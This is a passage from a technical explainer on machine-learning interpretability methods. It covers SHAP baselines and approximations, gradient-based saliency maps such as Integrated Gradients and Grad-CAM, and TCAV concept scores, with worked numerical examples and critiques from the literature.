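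So neither result is a mistake. The SHAP values divide up the 2-point difference between this patient's score and that of a patient with no symptoms. LIME's weights describe how the score tends to change as symptoms come and go, with cases like this one counting most. The description is poor, since the formula's $R^2$ is only about 0.02. Such disagreement isn't limited to invented scores. In their 2016 paper, Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's kernel and the kernel that yields Shapley values could give effects in opposite directions for a decision tree with ten features.

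The patient may well want to know instead what would happen to the score if the fever went away. It would rise by 3, from 2 to 5, but someone could wrongly take fever's SHAP value of +1 to mean that the score would fall by 1. LIME's weight has the right sign here but is nine times too small. Researchers have since proved more generally that SHAP values can mislead people about how a model responds to changes in its input.

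### Asking people to divide the credit

Lundberg and Lee also asked people recruited online to divide credit themselves. One group of 30 learned how the sickness score works and divided the credit for a score of 2 between the two symptoms. Another group of 52 read a story about three men who earned money based on the best score any of them got on a set of questions. The first man got five right, the second four and the third none, so together they earned $5. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, because the first two men share the first four dollars equally and only the first man accounts for the fifth.

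People's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, an older method for neural networks. But the paper reports only the most common answer in each group, so it is hard to tell how many people divided the credit differently.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) reports a similar study with 34 people. They saw a small decision tree for the risk of a disease and learned that a patient's fever and cough had raised the risk from 20 to 80. They could divide the 60 points between the two symptoms however they liked. Most often they split the points equally, as SHAP does. The next most common choice was to give more to fever, which came first in the tree, and the least common was to give more to cough.

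These studies test whether SHAP agrees with people's intuitions about how to divide credit among features. Lundberg and Lee state the assumption behind this, that a good explanation should match the one given by people who understand the model. But their participants already knew how the score worked, so the results can't show whether SHAP helps anyone understand a model they don't know. Someone who saw only the two values of +1 would probably guess that a patient with just a fever scores 1, when the model gives that patient 5.

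The wording of the task also suited SHAP, because participants had to assign credit for a total, and SHAP divides a total among features. If they had instead been asked how the score would change without the fever, the correct answer would have been a rise of 3, and neither SHAP nor LIME would have matched it.

### What stands in for a missing feature

The theorem determines how to divide the credit once $v(S)$ is known for every set of features, but it doesn't define the model's output "without cough". In the sickness example, it seems obvious to use the output for a patient who doesn't have a cough, which makes a patient with no symptoms the baseline.

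Suppose the baseline is instead a population in which all four combinations of symptoms are equally common. The average score is then 3. It is 3.5 among all patients with a fever, and also 3.5 among all patients with a cough. If fever comes first, it adds 0.5. If it comes second, it takes the score from 3.5 to 2 and adds −1.5. Fever's SHAP value is the average of these, −0.5, and cough's is the same. Together they account for the 1-point difference between the patient's score and the average. Only the baseline has changed, but both symptoms now count against a high score.

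A single fixed baseline can be arbitrary. Chen, Covert and colleagues describe a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, with a baseline of zero for all three. A man's gender gets a value of 0 if men are coded as 0 in the data and −10 if they are coded as 1, although the model makes the same predictions either way.

For this reason most people average over many possible values of the missing features. There are two common ways to do it. The marginal average takes the missing values from records in the data, whatever the values of the features that are present:

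$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\big]$$

Here $x_S$ stands for the values that stay fixed and $X_{\bar{S}}$ for the values drawn from the data. The conditional average uses only values that go together with the ones already known:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

If the features are independent, the two averages are the same. Otherwise they can differ a lot, even for a very simple model. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) gives the example of a model that outputs its first feature and doesn't use its second. Suppose such a model outputs 1 for anyone with a fever and 0 for everyone else, whether or not they have a cough. In the data, half of the people have both symptoms and half have neither. The average output is 0.5, and a patient with both symptoms gets 1.

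With marginal averages, fever gets the whole difference of 0.5 and cough gets nothing. With conditional averages, each gets 0.25. Everyone with a cough also has a fever, so once the cough is known, the expected output rises to 1 and learning about the fever doesn't change it. If the fever is known first, learning about the cough doesn't change the output either.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used health records from 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but conditional SHAP values still gave it credit because it is correlated with features the model used. Marginal SHAP values gave it none.

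The marginal average gives no credit to a feature the model never uses, but to do this it has to run the model on combinations of feature values that don't occur. In the example with two symptoms, it needs the model's output for a person with a fever and no cough, and the data contain no such person. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) points out that some of these combinations may be physically impossible, as some of LIME's altered copies are.

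Conditional averages avoid impossible inputs but are much harder to calculate. If the known feature is a height of 5.879 feet, hardly anyone in the data will match it exactly, and with several known features there may be no match at all. Researchers therefore accept near matches, assume that the data follow a convenient distribution, or train another model to estimate the missing values. All of these methods introduce errors, which are hard to measure because the true averages are unknown.

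Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on the purpose. A person who has been refused a loan wants to know about the bank's model, so marginal values are the better choice. They tested this with a model of loan defaults by setting each applicant's features to the average, one by one, starting with those that SHAP ranked highest. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. But for the kind of model they used, a feature's marginal SHAP value is exactly the change in the prediction when that feature is set to the average, so the marginal ranking was almost certain to do better.

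A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug's success cares less about any particular model. Chen, Janizek and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Their model tended to use only one gene from a group of correlated genes. Ranking the genes by conditional SHAP values recovered more of the 40, because these values also gave credit to correlated genes that the model hadn't used. Training a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes has the same benefit.

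Conditional values might also help someone who suspects that a model is using other features as stand-ins for a sensitive one its makers left out, such as race. Credit for race would be a warning sign, since it would show that race carries information about the model's output, but a simple check of the correlations could show that too.

Researchers haven't settled on which average SHAP should use. Lundberg and Lee defined it with conditional averages in 2017, but suggested marginal averages as an easier-to-compute approximation. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, while *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) and *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) use the marginal one. A published SHAP value is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which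 average and which baseline records were used.

### Getting the values in reasonable time

An exact calculation requires the model's output for every subset of the features. With 20 features there are 1,048,576 subsets, and averaging the output for each one over 100 records takes more than 100 million runs of the model. Van Batenburg estimated that calculating a single exact value for a photograph of a guitar would take at least 300 years. Explaining the photograph with an approximation took about ten minutes.

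The simplest approximation draws some of the orders at random and averages what each feature adds in them. Kernel SHAP, which is LIME's regression with new weights and no penalty for complexity, usually needs fewer runs of the model. A copy of the input that keeps $s$ of the $M$ features gets the weight

$$\pi(s) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

With four features, a copy that keeps one or three of them gets a weight of 0.25, and a copy that keeps two gets 0.125. Nearly empty copies therefore count as much as nearly complete ones, unlike in LIME. The formula divides by zero for the complete input and the empty one, so in practice the regression has to match the model exactly in those two cases.

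In the sickness example, the fitted formula must then give 0 for a patient with no symptoms and 2 for a patient with both, so the two values must add up to 2. The best fit to the remaining cases is +1 for each symptom, the same as before. The formula gives 1 for a patient with only a fever, far from the true score of 5. So Kernel SHAP can recover the exact Shapley values even when its formula fits badly.

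With many features, Kernel SHAP has to use a random sample of subsets, so its values vary from run to run. Chen, Covert and colleagues compared several sampling methods on models with 10, 79 and 280 features. For the two smaller models, the most efficient method was a version of Kernel SHAP that pairs each subset with a second subset containing all the other features. For the largest model, methods did better if they took more samples for the features whose effects varied most.

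Tree SHAP avoids sampling, but works only for decision trees and models that combine many of them. A tree reaches each of its outputs, or leaves, through a short series of tests, so only the features in those tests matter for that leaf. The algorithm calculates each feature's share for one leaf at a time, then adds up the results over all leaves and trees. This gives exact marginal values in time proportional to the size of the trees and the number of baseline records.

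Another version of Tree SHAP doesn't need baseline records. When it reaches a test on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training examples went each way. The result approximates the conditional values, with an error that more computation won't remove. When features are correlated, the two versions can give different explanations of the same prediction, so users need to know which one their software runs.

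For neural networks, Deep SHAP combines Shapley values with DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares the network's activations for the input with those for a reference input, then works backwards through the layers to assign the difference in output to the features. Deep SHAP calculates Shapley values for small parts of the network, such as a step that takes the largest of several numbers, then chains them together. This is fast because the running time depends on the size of the network and the number of reference inputs, rather than the number of subsets of features. But the chaining treats each part as if it were linear, and most networks aren't linear, so the values are only approximate.

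## Saliency maps: scoring the pixels of an image

The simplest saliency map is a picture of the gradient. It needs no baseline and, unlike LIME and Kernel SHAP, no altered copies of the photograph.

### The gradient drawn as a picture

If a class's logit were a weighted sum of the pixels, the weights would show how much each pixel counted. The logit of a deep network is far more complicated than that, but for images $I$ very close to a particular photograph $I_0$ it behaves almost like a weighted sum:

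$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The weights $w$ are the gradient at the photograph. Simonyan and colleagues introduced these maps for deep image classifiers, and credited Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique from 2010. Each pixel has three weights, one per colour. They ignored the signs and kept the largest, where $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's row and column and $k$ the colour:

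$$M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$$

A bright pixel in the heatmap marks an image pixel where a small change would move the logit a lot if the other pixels stayed the same. The map doesn't show whether brightening that image pixel would raise or lower the logit, or what would happen if the whole object disappeared. A bright patch over a dog also doesn't mean the network recognised a dog there.

Simonyan and colleagues expected the bright pixels to lie on the object, and they often do. They used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a contest, although their network had learned only from labels. With five guesses per picture, their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had more detailed training data. This shows that the maps are fairly good at finding objects, but it is weaker evidence about what the predictions depended on, which could be something next to the object.

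Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, made images in which they knew which part was useful. Each image had a block with a handwritten digit, which determined the label, and a block with a meaningless square with two diagonals, placed one above the other in random order. The gradient maps of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues attributed this to "feature leakage", in which a map highlights a place because the digit appears there in other images.

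The gradient correctly measures the effect of small changes to these images. The network has to detect a digit in either place, so changing the meaningless block may well affect the logit. But it would be a mistake to take that block as evidence for the prediction.

### When the gradient is zero

A feature can matter a great deal and still have a gradient of zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a tiny network with one input:

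$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

The output rises with $x$ until $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. Raising $x$ from 0 to 2 therefore raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0 because a small change in $x$ there doesn't affect the output. Researchers call this saturation. Similarly, when a network's score for "dog" is already near its maximum, the gradient for the pixels of the dog's ears may be close to 0, even if the ears contributed to the score.

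One early modification multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes this product as an estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero, assuming the slope stays the same along the way. For a linear model the estimate is exact, and the product is the pixel's contribution to the score. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) says the product can address saturation, but it doesn't in the example above, where it gives $2 \times 0 = 0$.

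Shrikumar and colleagues preferred DeepLIFT, the method that Deep SHAP builds on, partly for this reason. They trained a network to detect DNA sequences that contained two patterns, GATA and CAGATG. Gradient times input missed GATA, while DeepLIFT gave both patterns high scores.

### Integrated Gradients and its baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with saturation by measuring the gradient at many points instead of one. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, and changes it gradually into the photograph $x$. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the total change in that pixel:

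$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 along the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 along the second half. The average slope is 0.5 and $x$ changes by 2, so Integrated Gradients gives $x$ a score of $0.5 \times 2 = 1$.

As in SHAP, the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, a property called completeness. With only one feature, the score must equal that change, which makes it easy to see the effect of the baseline:

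| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score for $x = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 or more | 1 | 0 |

The input and the network are the same in every row. A baseline of 1 or more lies on the flat part of the curve, so the method gives the same result as the plain gradient.

For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has no visible content and that the model scores near zero. They used a black image. Random noise would also qualify, but they note that black may show edges more cleanly, a reason based on the map's appearance rather than its faithfulness to the model.

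As with black patches in LIME, a pixel that already matches the baseline gets no credit, because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. If a network identifies a black ball on a white background, all the credit goes to the background with a black baseline and to the ball with a white one.

In practice a computer approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5% of the right total. Because of completeness, a user can check the approximation by adding up the scores and comparing the total with the change in output, though a matching total doesn't show that the right pixels got the credit.

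SHAP can divide the same total differently. For example, a model might output the smaller of two features, with baselines of 0 and inputs of 1 and 3. Along the straight path from baseline to input, the first feature is always the smaller, so Integrated Gradients gives it the whole score of 1. SHAP switches the features from their baseline values to their input values one at a time and averages the results over both orders. Whichever feature is switched second raises the output from 0 to 1, so each gets 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

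They also argued that Integrated Gradients was the only method of its kind to satisfy certain reasonable requirements, including equal credit for features with identical roles. As with SHAP, the original uniqueness claims did not hold. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) cites two papers with counterexamples and proves four new uniqueness results. These strengthen the case for the formula, but a user still has to choose the baseline.

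Sundararajan and colleagues used the method to find a fault in a network that predicted the activity of molecules. They noticed that several atoms had identical scores although they had different neighbours. The cause was a design flaw that kept the network from combining information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

### Three ways to get a clearer picture

Plain gradient maps tend to look like scattered dots. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the gradient changes sharply over tiny distances. They added so little noise to a photograph that nobody could see the difference, and the gradient at a single pixel swung widely while the predicted class stayed the same. Their remedy was to average the maps of $n$ noisy copies:

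$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_m), \qquad \varepsilon_m \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The maps looked best with a noise level of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. In the saturation example, noise with a standard deviation of 1 would push about 16% of the copies below $x = 1$, where the slope is 1, so the average slope would be about 0.16 instead of 0. SmoothGrad therefore helps a little with saturation, and how much depends on $\sigma$.

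Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye and acknowledged that the scattered dots might accurately show how the network works. If so, smoothing would remove part of the explanation.

*Guided Backpropagation* gets its sharp images by altering the backward pass itself. Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. On the backward pass, an ordinary gradient signal $R$ gets through a ReLU only if the unit's input $a$ was positive. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced a stricter rule, in which the signal must be positive too:

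$$R_{\text{passed on}} = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } a > 0 \text{ and } R > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If a signal of −2 reaches an active unit during the backward pass, ordinary backpropagation passes it on, while Guided Backpropagation sets it to zero. The rule of dropping negative signals comes from an earlier method in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). The resulting map leaves out evidence against a class at every layer and is no longer the true gradient of anything the network computes.

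It also has trouble telling classes apart. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, used it on a photograph of a cat and a dog, and the map for "tiger cat" looked almost the same as the map for "boxer". Their own method, Grad-CAM, works with the last convolutional layer, whose activations form a stack of small grids. Each grid $A^k$ records where in the picture the network has detected some pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each grid to get a weight, then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero:

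$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

$Z$ is the number of cells in a grid. Suppose one grid has a weight of 0.5 for "cat" and another has a weight of −0.2. A cell with an activation of 4 in the first grid and 3 in the second gets $0.5 \times 4 - 0.2 \times 3 = 1.4$. A cell with activations of 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which is set to 0. For the photograph of the cat and dog, the "cat" map covered only the cat and the "boxer" map covered only the dog.

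Grad-CAM's maps are coarse, so Selvaraju and colleagues also multiplied them by Guided Backpropagation to bring out details such as the cat's stripes. The added detail makes the map more convincing, but not necessarily more faithful to the network. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised networks' weights, the maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, as they should, but those from Guided Backpropagation and the combined method barely did.

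### Choices that change what a viewer sees

The same gradients can produce quite different pictures, depending on how each pixel's values are combined. Suppose the gradients for one pixel's three colours are 0.3, −0.3 and 0.1, and those for another pixel are all 0.2. Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest absolute value, which makes the first pixel brighter, at 0.3 against 0.2. Adding the signed values instead makes the second brighter, at 0.6 against 0.1.

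Whether a saliency map should show the sign of each gradient depends on the images. Handwritten digits in the usual dataset are always white on black, so a positive gradient has a consistent meaning. In ordinary photographs, Smilkov and colleagues got clearer maps from absolute values. Brightening a white ball on a dark background may help a network recognise it, while brightening a dark ball on a white background may do the opposite. Absolute values can highlight the ball in both cases, but they hide the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it, which a two-colour scale shows.

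A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, which can leave almost the whole map black. Smilkov and colleagues capped the values at the 99th percentile, which makes the map readable but gives the top 1% of pixels the same brightness. Software also tends to stretch each map to fill the colour scale, so a map with only tiny scores can look as bright as one with large scores.

Methods that multiply the gradient by the image, such as gradient times input, can add the photograph's edges to the map even where the gradient has none. Adebayo and colleagues found that an edge detector, a simple program that doesn't use the network at all, produced pictures very similar to some saliency maps. A crisp outline of a bird in a saliency map is therefore poor evidence that the network used the bird's outline.

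A saliency map can also mislead by being too coarse. A typical Grad-CAM map has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224 by 224 photograph. Software enlarges the map and blends neighbouring cells into smooth blobs. If a blob covers a husky's paws and the snow around them, the map can't show which of the two mattered.

### Where, but not what

Even a perfectly sharp map has only one number per pixel, so it doesn't show how the model combines pixels. Suppose one model adds two pixels and another multiplies them, and both pixels have a brightness of 1. The gradient is 1 for each pixel in both models, so the maps are identical. But if one pixel's brightness drops to 0, the first model's output falls by half and the second's falls to zero. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline also gives identical maps once software rescales them to the same range. Sundararajan and colleagues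 acknowledge that their method doesn't address interactions between features or the network's logic.

In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022), a map for a bird called the northern flicker highlights its head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. The map doesn't show whether the network used the stripe's colour, its shape or both. In another example, the maps for portraits of three people of different ages all highlight the eyes. Further analysis suggested that the network had responded to large irises in a child, more visible whites of the eyes in a young adult, and wrinkles in an older person, differences that the maps alone don't show.

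*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows essentially identical heatmaps of a husky photograph for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". Rudin criticises the habit of showing a map only for the correct label, because highlighting the dog's face seems like a good reason to say "husky" until the viewer sees the same map for "flute".

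Drawing a second map for a wrong label takes little computation, and Smilkov and colleagues also subtracted one class's map from another's. Grad-CAM also separates classes well when the evidence for them is in different places. None of these methods shows what the network found in a region that counts towards both labels. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) adds that different saliency methods often give different results, so it can even be unclear which map shows the right place.

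### Adding concepts to the map

Achtibat and colleagues tried to fill this gap with Concept Relevance Propagation. It builds on an older method that starts with the network's output and divides it among the units of each earlier layer, back to the pixels. The new version lets the signal through only one chosen part of a layer at a time, producing a separate map for each. It then shows pieces of other photographs for which that part mattered most. For the flicker, these suggested that dotted feathers contributed more than the red spot or the black eye.

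The separate maps contain more information than the combined one, but they divide up the older method's scores, so any errors in those scores carry over. People also have to decide what the example pictures have in common. Achtibat and colleagues say that names such as "red spot" reflect their own subjective reading.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) automates the naming of concepts. A language model suggests visible attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak", and another program finds them in photographs. ConEx then looks for a direction in the network's activations that corresponds to each attribute, and maps where the attribute appears and how much it contributes to the prediction. The maps for single concepts currently work only for convolutional networks.

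On ImageNet, ConEx did better than eight established saliency methods in tests that add or remove the highlighted pixels. Feeding Grad-CAM's scores into ConEx improved the deletion score from 12.68 to 8.92, where lower is better. But ConEx weights each concept by blanking out its region and measuring how far the class probability falls. Deletion tests measure much the same thing, which gives ConEx an advantage. It also led on all three measures in a test with artificial birds whose parts can be removed, but by only 0.02 to 0.04 over the best rival. This is modest evidence that ConEx is more faithful to the model, and it mainly concerns whether ConEx finds the parts that mattered, not whether it names the concepts correctly. If ConEx labels a concept "yellow beak", the network may be responding to the beak's shape rather than its color.

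### Training networks to have clearer maps

Another approach changes the network instead of the map's formula. Adversarial training slightly alters each training image to cause as much error as possible, and trains the network to classify the altered image correctly. Shah and colleagues found that the gradients of networks trained this way highlighted the digit and little of the meaningless block.

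Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, combined adversarial training with a step that blurs the network's early activations. On three image datasets, adversarial training concentrated the maps on fewer pixels and made them steadier when the input was noisy. But it also made the maps change more for a given change in the logits, and the blurring reduced this problem.

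The effect on faithfulness was less clear. Bhusal and colleagues measured it on each dataset by removing the pixels that plain gradients or Integrated Gradients ranked highly, which gave six cases. The combined method scored higher than ordinary training in five of them, by 0.01 to 0.07, and lower in the sixth. Compared with adversarial training alone, it scored higher in three, the same in one and lower in two. These comparisons are also between different networks, which may react differently to missing pixels.

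The combined method produced clearer maps but made the networks considerably less accurate. On ImageNette, a set of ten easy classes of photographs, accuracy fell from 96.3% with ordinary training to 66.6%. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, it fell from 90.9% to 80.8%. Yet when 65 graduate students rated maps from CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images, their average trust in the model's classification rose from 2.02 to 3.14 out of 5 because the maps looked better.

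Retraining also doesn't help someone who needs to understand a network already in use, because the clearer map describes the new network, which may rely on different features.

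## TCAV: how much "striped" matters to "zebra"

Saliency maps show which parts of a picture a network responded to, but not which properties of those parts. TCAV measures how sensitive the logit for "zebra" is to a chosen property, such as "striped".

### From example pictures to a score

To define the concept, the user collects pictures that show it, such as striped shirts and striped wallpaper, along with random pictures for comparison. For one class, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures of each concept, which they found with an image search engine.

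The user then picks one layer of the trained network and records its activations for every picture. If the layer has $m$ units, each picture becomes a point in $m$-dimensional space. A linear classifier finds a flat boundary in this space that separates most of the striped pictures from most of the random ones. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the unit vector perpendicular to this boundary that points towards the striped side.

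The next step uses pictures of zebras. Let $f_l(x)$ be the activations that picture $x$ produces at layer $l$, and let $h_{l,k}$ be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the logit for class $k$. The picture's sensitivity to the concept is the rate at which the logit changes as the activations move along the CAV, $v$:

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x) + \epsilon v\big) - h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v$$

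The dot means that each entry of the gradient is multiplied by the matching entry of the CAV, and the products are added up. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures $X_k$ that have a positive sensitivity:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

Suppose a layer has only two units, the CAV for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8), and there are four pictures of zebras.

| Gradient of the "zebra" logit | Calculation | Sensitivity |
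|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 | 2.0 |
| (−1, 2) | 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 2 | 1.0 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.14 |
| (1, −2) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−2) | −1.0 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.75. The sensitivity of 0.14 counts as much as the sensitivity of 2.0. A concept with a tiny positive effect on every zebra would score 1, while one with a large positive effect on half of them and a tiny negative effect on the rest would score 0.5. TCAV scores therefore rank concepts by how consistently they raise the logit, which people can easily mistake for how much they matter.

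Kim and colleagues mention that a score could take the sizes of the sensitivities into account. However, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) point out in *Best of both worlds* that these sizes have no natural scale. They also have the saturation problem of plain gradients, since a sensitivity describes only the effect of a very small step. The same sensitivity could accompany a rise in the class's probability from 0.1 to 0.9 or from 0.9 to 0.92.

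### Telling a real concept from a random one

A classifier will find some boundary between any two sets of pictures, even if both are random, so any set of pictures will produce a CAV and a TCAV score. To screen out meaningless results, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, with a stricter threshold because they run more than one test. At one layer, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test.

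Schrouff and colleagues, who include Kim, noticed that the released software compares the concept's scores with those of CAVs trained on random pictures, rather than with 0.5. Readers of a published TCAV result may need to know which test the software ran.

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, found that the t-test was far too lenient. They tested concepts that seemed irrelevant to the class: textures for "great white shark" and colours for "apron". Under the t-test, all of these concepts were significant. They propose a permutation test instead, which involves shuffling the labels that mark which pictures show the concept, training new CAVs on the shuffled labels, and counting how often these get a score at least as extreme as the real CAV's. With this test and a correction for multiple tests, none of the concepts was significant.

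Some of the t-test's positive results may have been correct, since nobody knows for certain that the network doesn't use texture to recognise a shark. But a test that never rejects anything is of little use. Part of the problem is probably that the 500 runs change only the random pictures. When the concept pictures stay the same, the CAVs will resemble each other and give similar scores, whether or not the network uses that direction.

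### Zebras, fire engines and aprons

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Red mattered to "fire engine", stripes to "zebra" and Siberian huskies to "dogsled". Other results pointed to biases in the data. The concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron", and one racial group was relevant to "ping-pong ball", as an earlier study had suggested. For "dumbbell", arms scored higher than the other concepts. This agrees with earlier pictures generated to show what a network had learned to recognize as a dumbbell, which included an arm holding it.

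Many of these scores come from relative CAVs. To make one for "striped", the user replaces the random pictures with pictures of related concepts, such as dotted and meshed textures. The classifier then has to separate stripes from those textures, so it can't rely on something they all share, such as a repeated pattern. A high relative score for "striped" means that moving away from dots and meshes towards stripes tends to raise the "zebra" logit. The score could fall if the user chose different comparison textures.

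A CAV can also show what a set of example pictures contains. Kim and colleagues used a CAV for "CEO" to sort pictures of stripes, and the three closest matches were pinstripes, which may reflect the suits in the example pictures. A user who expected the CAV to capture seniority or authority would learn that it had at least partly captured clothing.

Most of these findings match what people would expect, which makes them plausible but is weaker evidence that they are faithful to the model. The paper's stronger evidence comes from networks trained on captioned pictures, where the researchers could estimate the right answer.

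TCAV also can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to test. It could have shown that the husky classifier relied on snow, but only if someone had collected pictures of snow. LIME could highlight the snow even if nobody suspected that it mattered.

### Grading damage to the retina

Kim and colleagues also tested a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. The grades run from 0 for no disease to 4 for the most severe form. Doctors grade the disease by looking for signs such as tiny bulges in blood vessels, called microaneurysms, and scars from laser treatment. For grade 4, the concepts doctors consider relevant had high TCAV scores, and an irrelevant one had a low score.

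The scores for grade 1 agreed less well with medical practice, because a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2 had a relatively high score. This might help explain why the network tended to place mild, grade 1 cases in grade 2. The doctor who advised the researchers said she would like to tell the model to put less emphasis on these aneurysms for grade 1.

This is a useful lead, but the score doesn't fully explain the over-grading. A positive sensitivity here means that stronger signs of these aneurysms would raise the logit for grade 1, which on its own would make the correct grade more likely. To cause the mistake, the aneurysms would have to raise the logit for grade 2 by more. TCAV scores can't show whether they do, because they leave out the size of both effects. The researchers also didn't report changing the network to see whether the errors went away.

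### Present in the activations, but unused

A network's activations can contain information that has little to do with its predictions. Schrouff and colleagues trained a small network to tell whether a bar in a noisy picture was horizontal or vertical. The bars were red or green, but colour was unrelated to the label, and the network classified every test picture correctly. A linear classifier could still identify the bar's colour from the activations. TCAV's test showed colour as significant in two of the network's three layers, and colour's supposed effect was positive in the first two layers but negative in the third.

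The sensitivities for colour were much smaller than those for orientation, a difference that the TCAV score ignores.

Schrouff and colleagues propose combining TCAV with Integrated Gradients. They average the sensitivity along a path from a baseline to the picture's activations, then multiply that average by how far the activations move along the CAV from the baseline. Averaging the results over the class takes their sizes into account, and with this method colour no longer appeared important. However, the user has to choose a baseline, and unlike ordinary Integrated Gradients scores, the results don't add up to the change in output.

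Pfau and colleagues also move the activations a fixed distance along the CAV, rather than a very small step, then run the rest of the network and record how the class's probability changes. To test this, they trained a network on images of lymph node tissue in which cancerous tissue had unusually high contrast. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and measured the true effect on the prediction. Their method ranked the images by sensitivity to contrast in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.85 with the true effect. The correlation for TCAV's sensitivities was −0.09, no better than chance. TCAV is meant for whole classes, so ranking single images is a hard test for it, but it computes its class scores from these same sensitivities.

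### Red triangles

When two concepts usually occur together, a CAV for one may also capture the other. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Explaining Explainability*, using artificial pictures of coloured, textured shapes. One network was trained on pictures with every combination of colour, shape and texture equally common. For the class "striped triangles", only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers.

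A second network learned from pictures in which only triangles were red. "Red" now had a high score as well, and its CAV was closer in direction to the one for "triangle" than before. The network correctly identified all 2,374 striped triangles among 5,000 test pictures, so Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably didn't use red and that the high score was misleading.

Their result shows that the network could recognise striped triangles without red, but red may still have counted as extra evidence, because anything red in the training pictures was a triangle. TCAV can't show whether it did, because the CAV for "red" mixes red with triangle. Showing the network a red striped square would be a more direct test.

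Concepts that exclude each other are also linked. The CAV for "red" tended to point away from those for "blue" and "green", so it partly represents "not blue" and "not green". Comparing the directions of several CAVs is an easy way to find such links before interpreting the scores.

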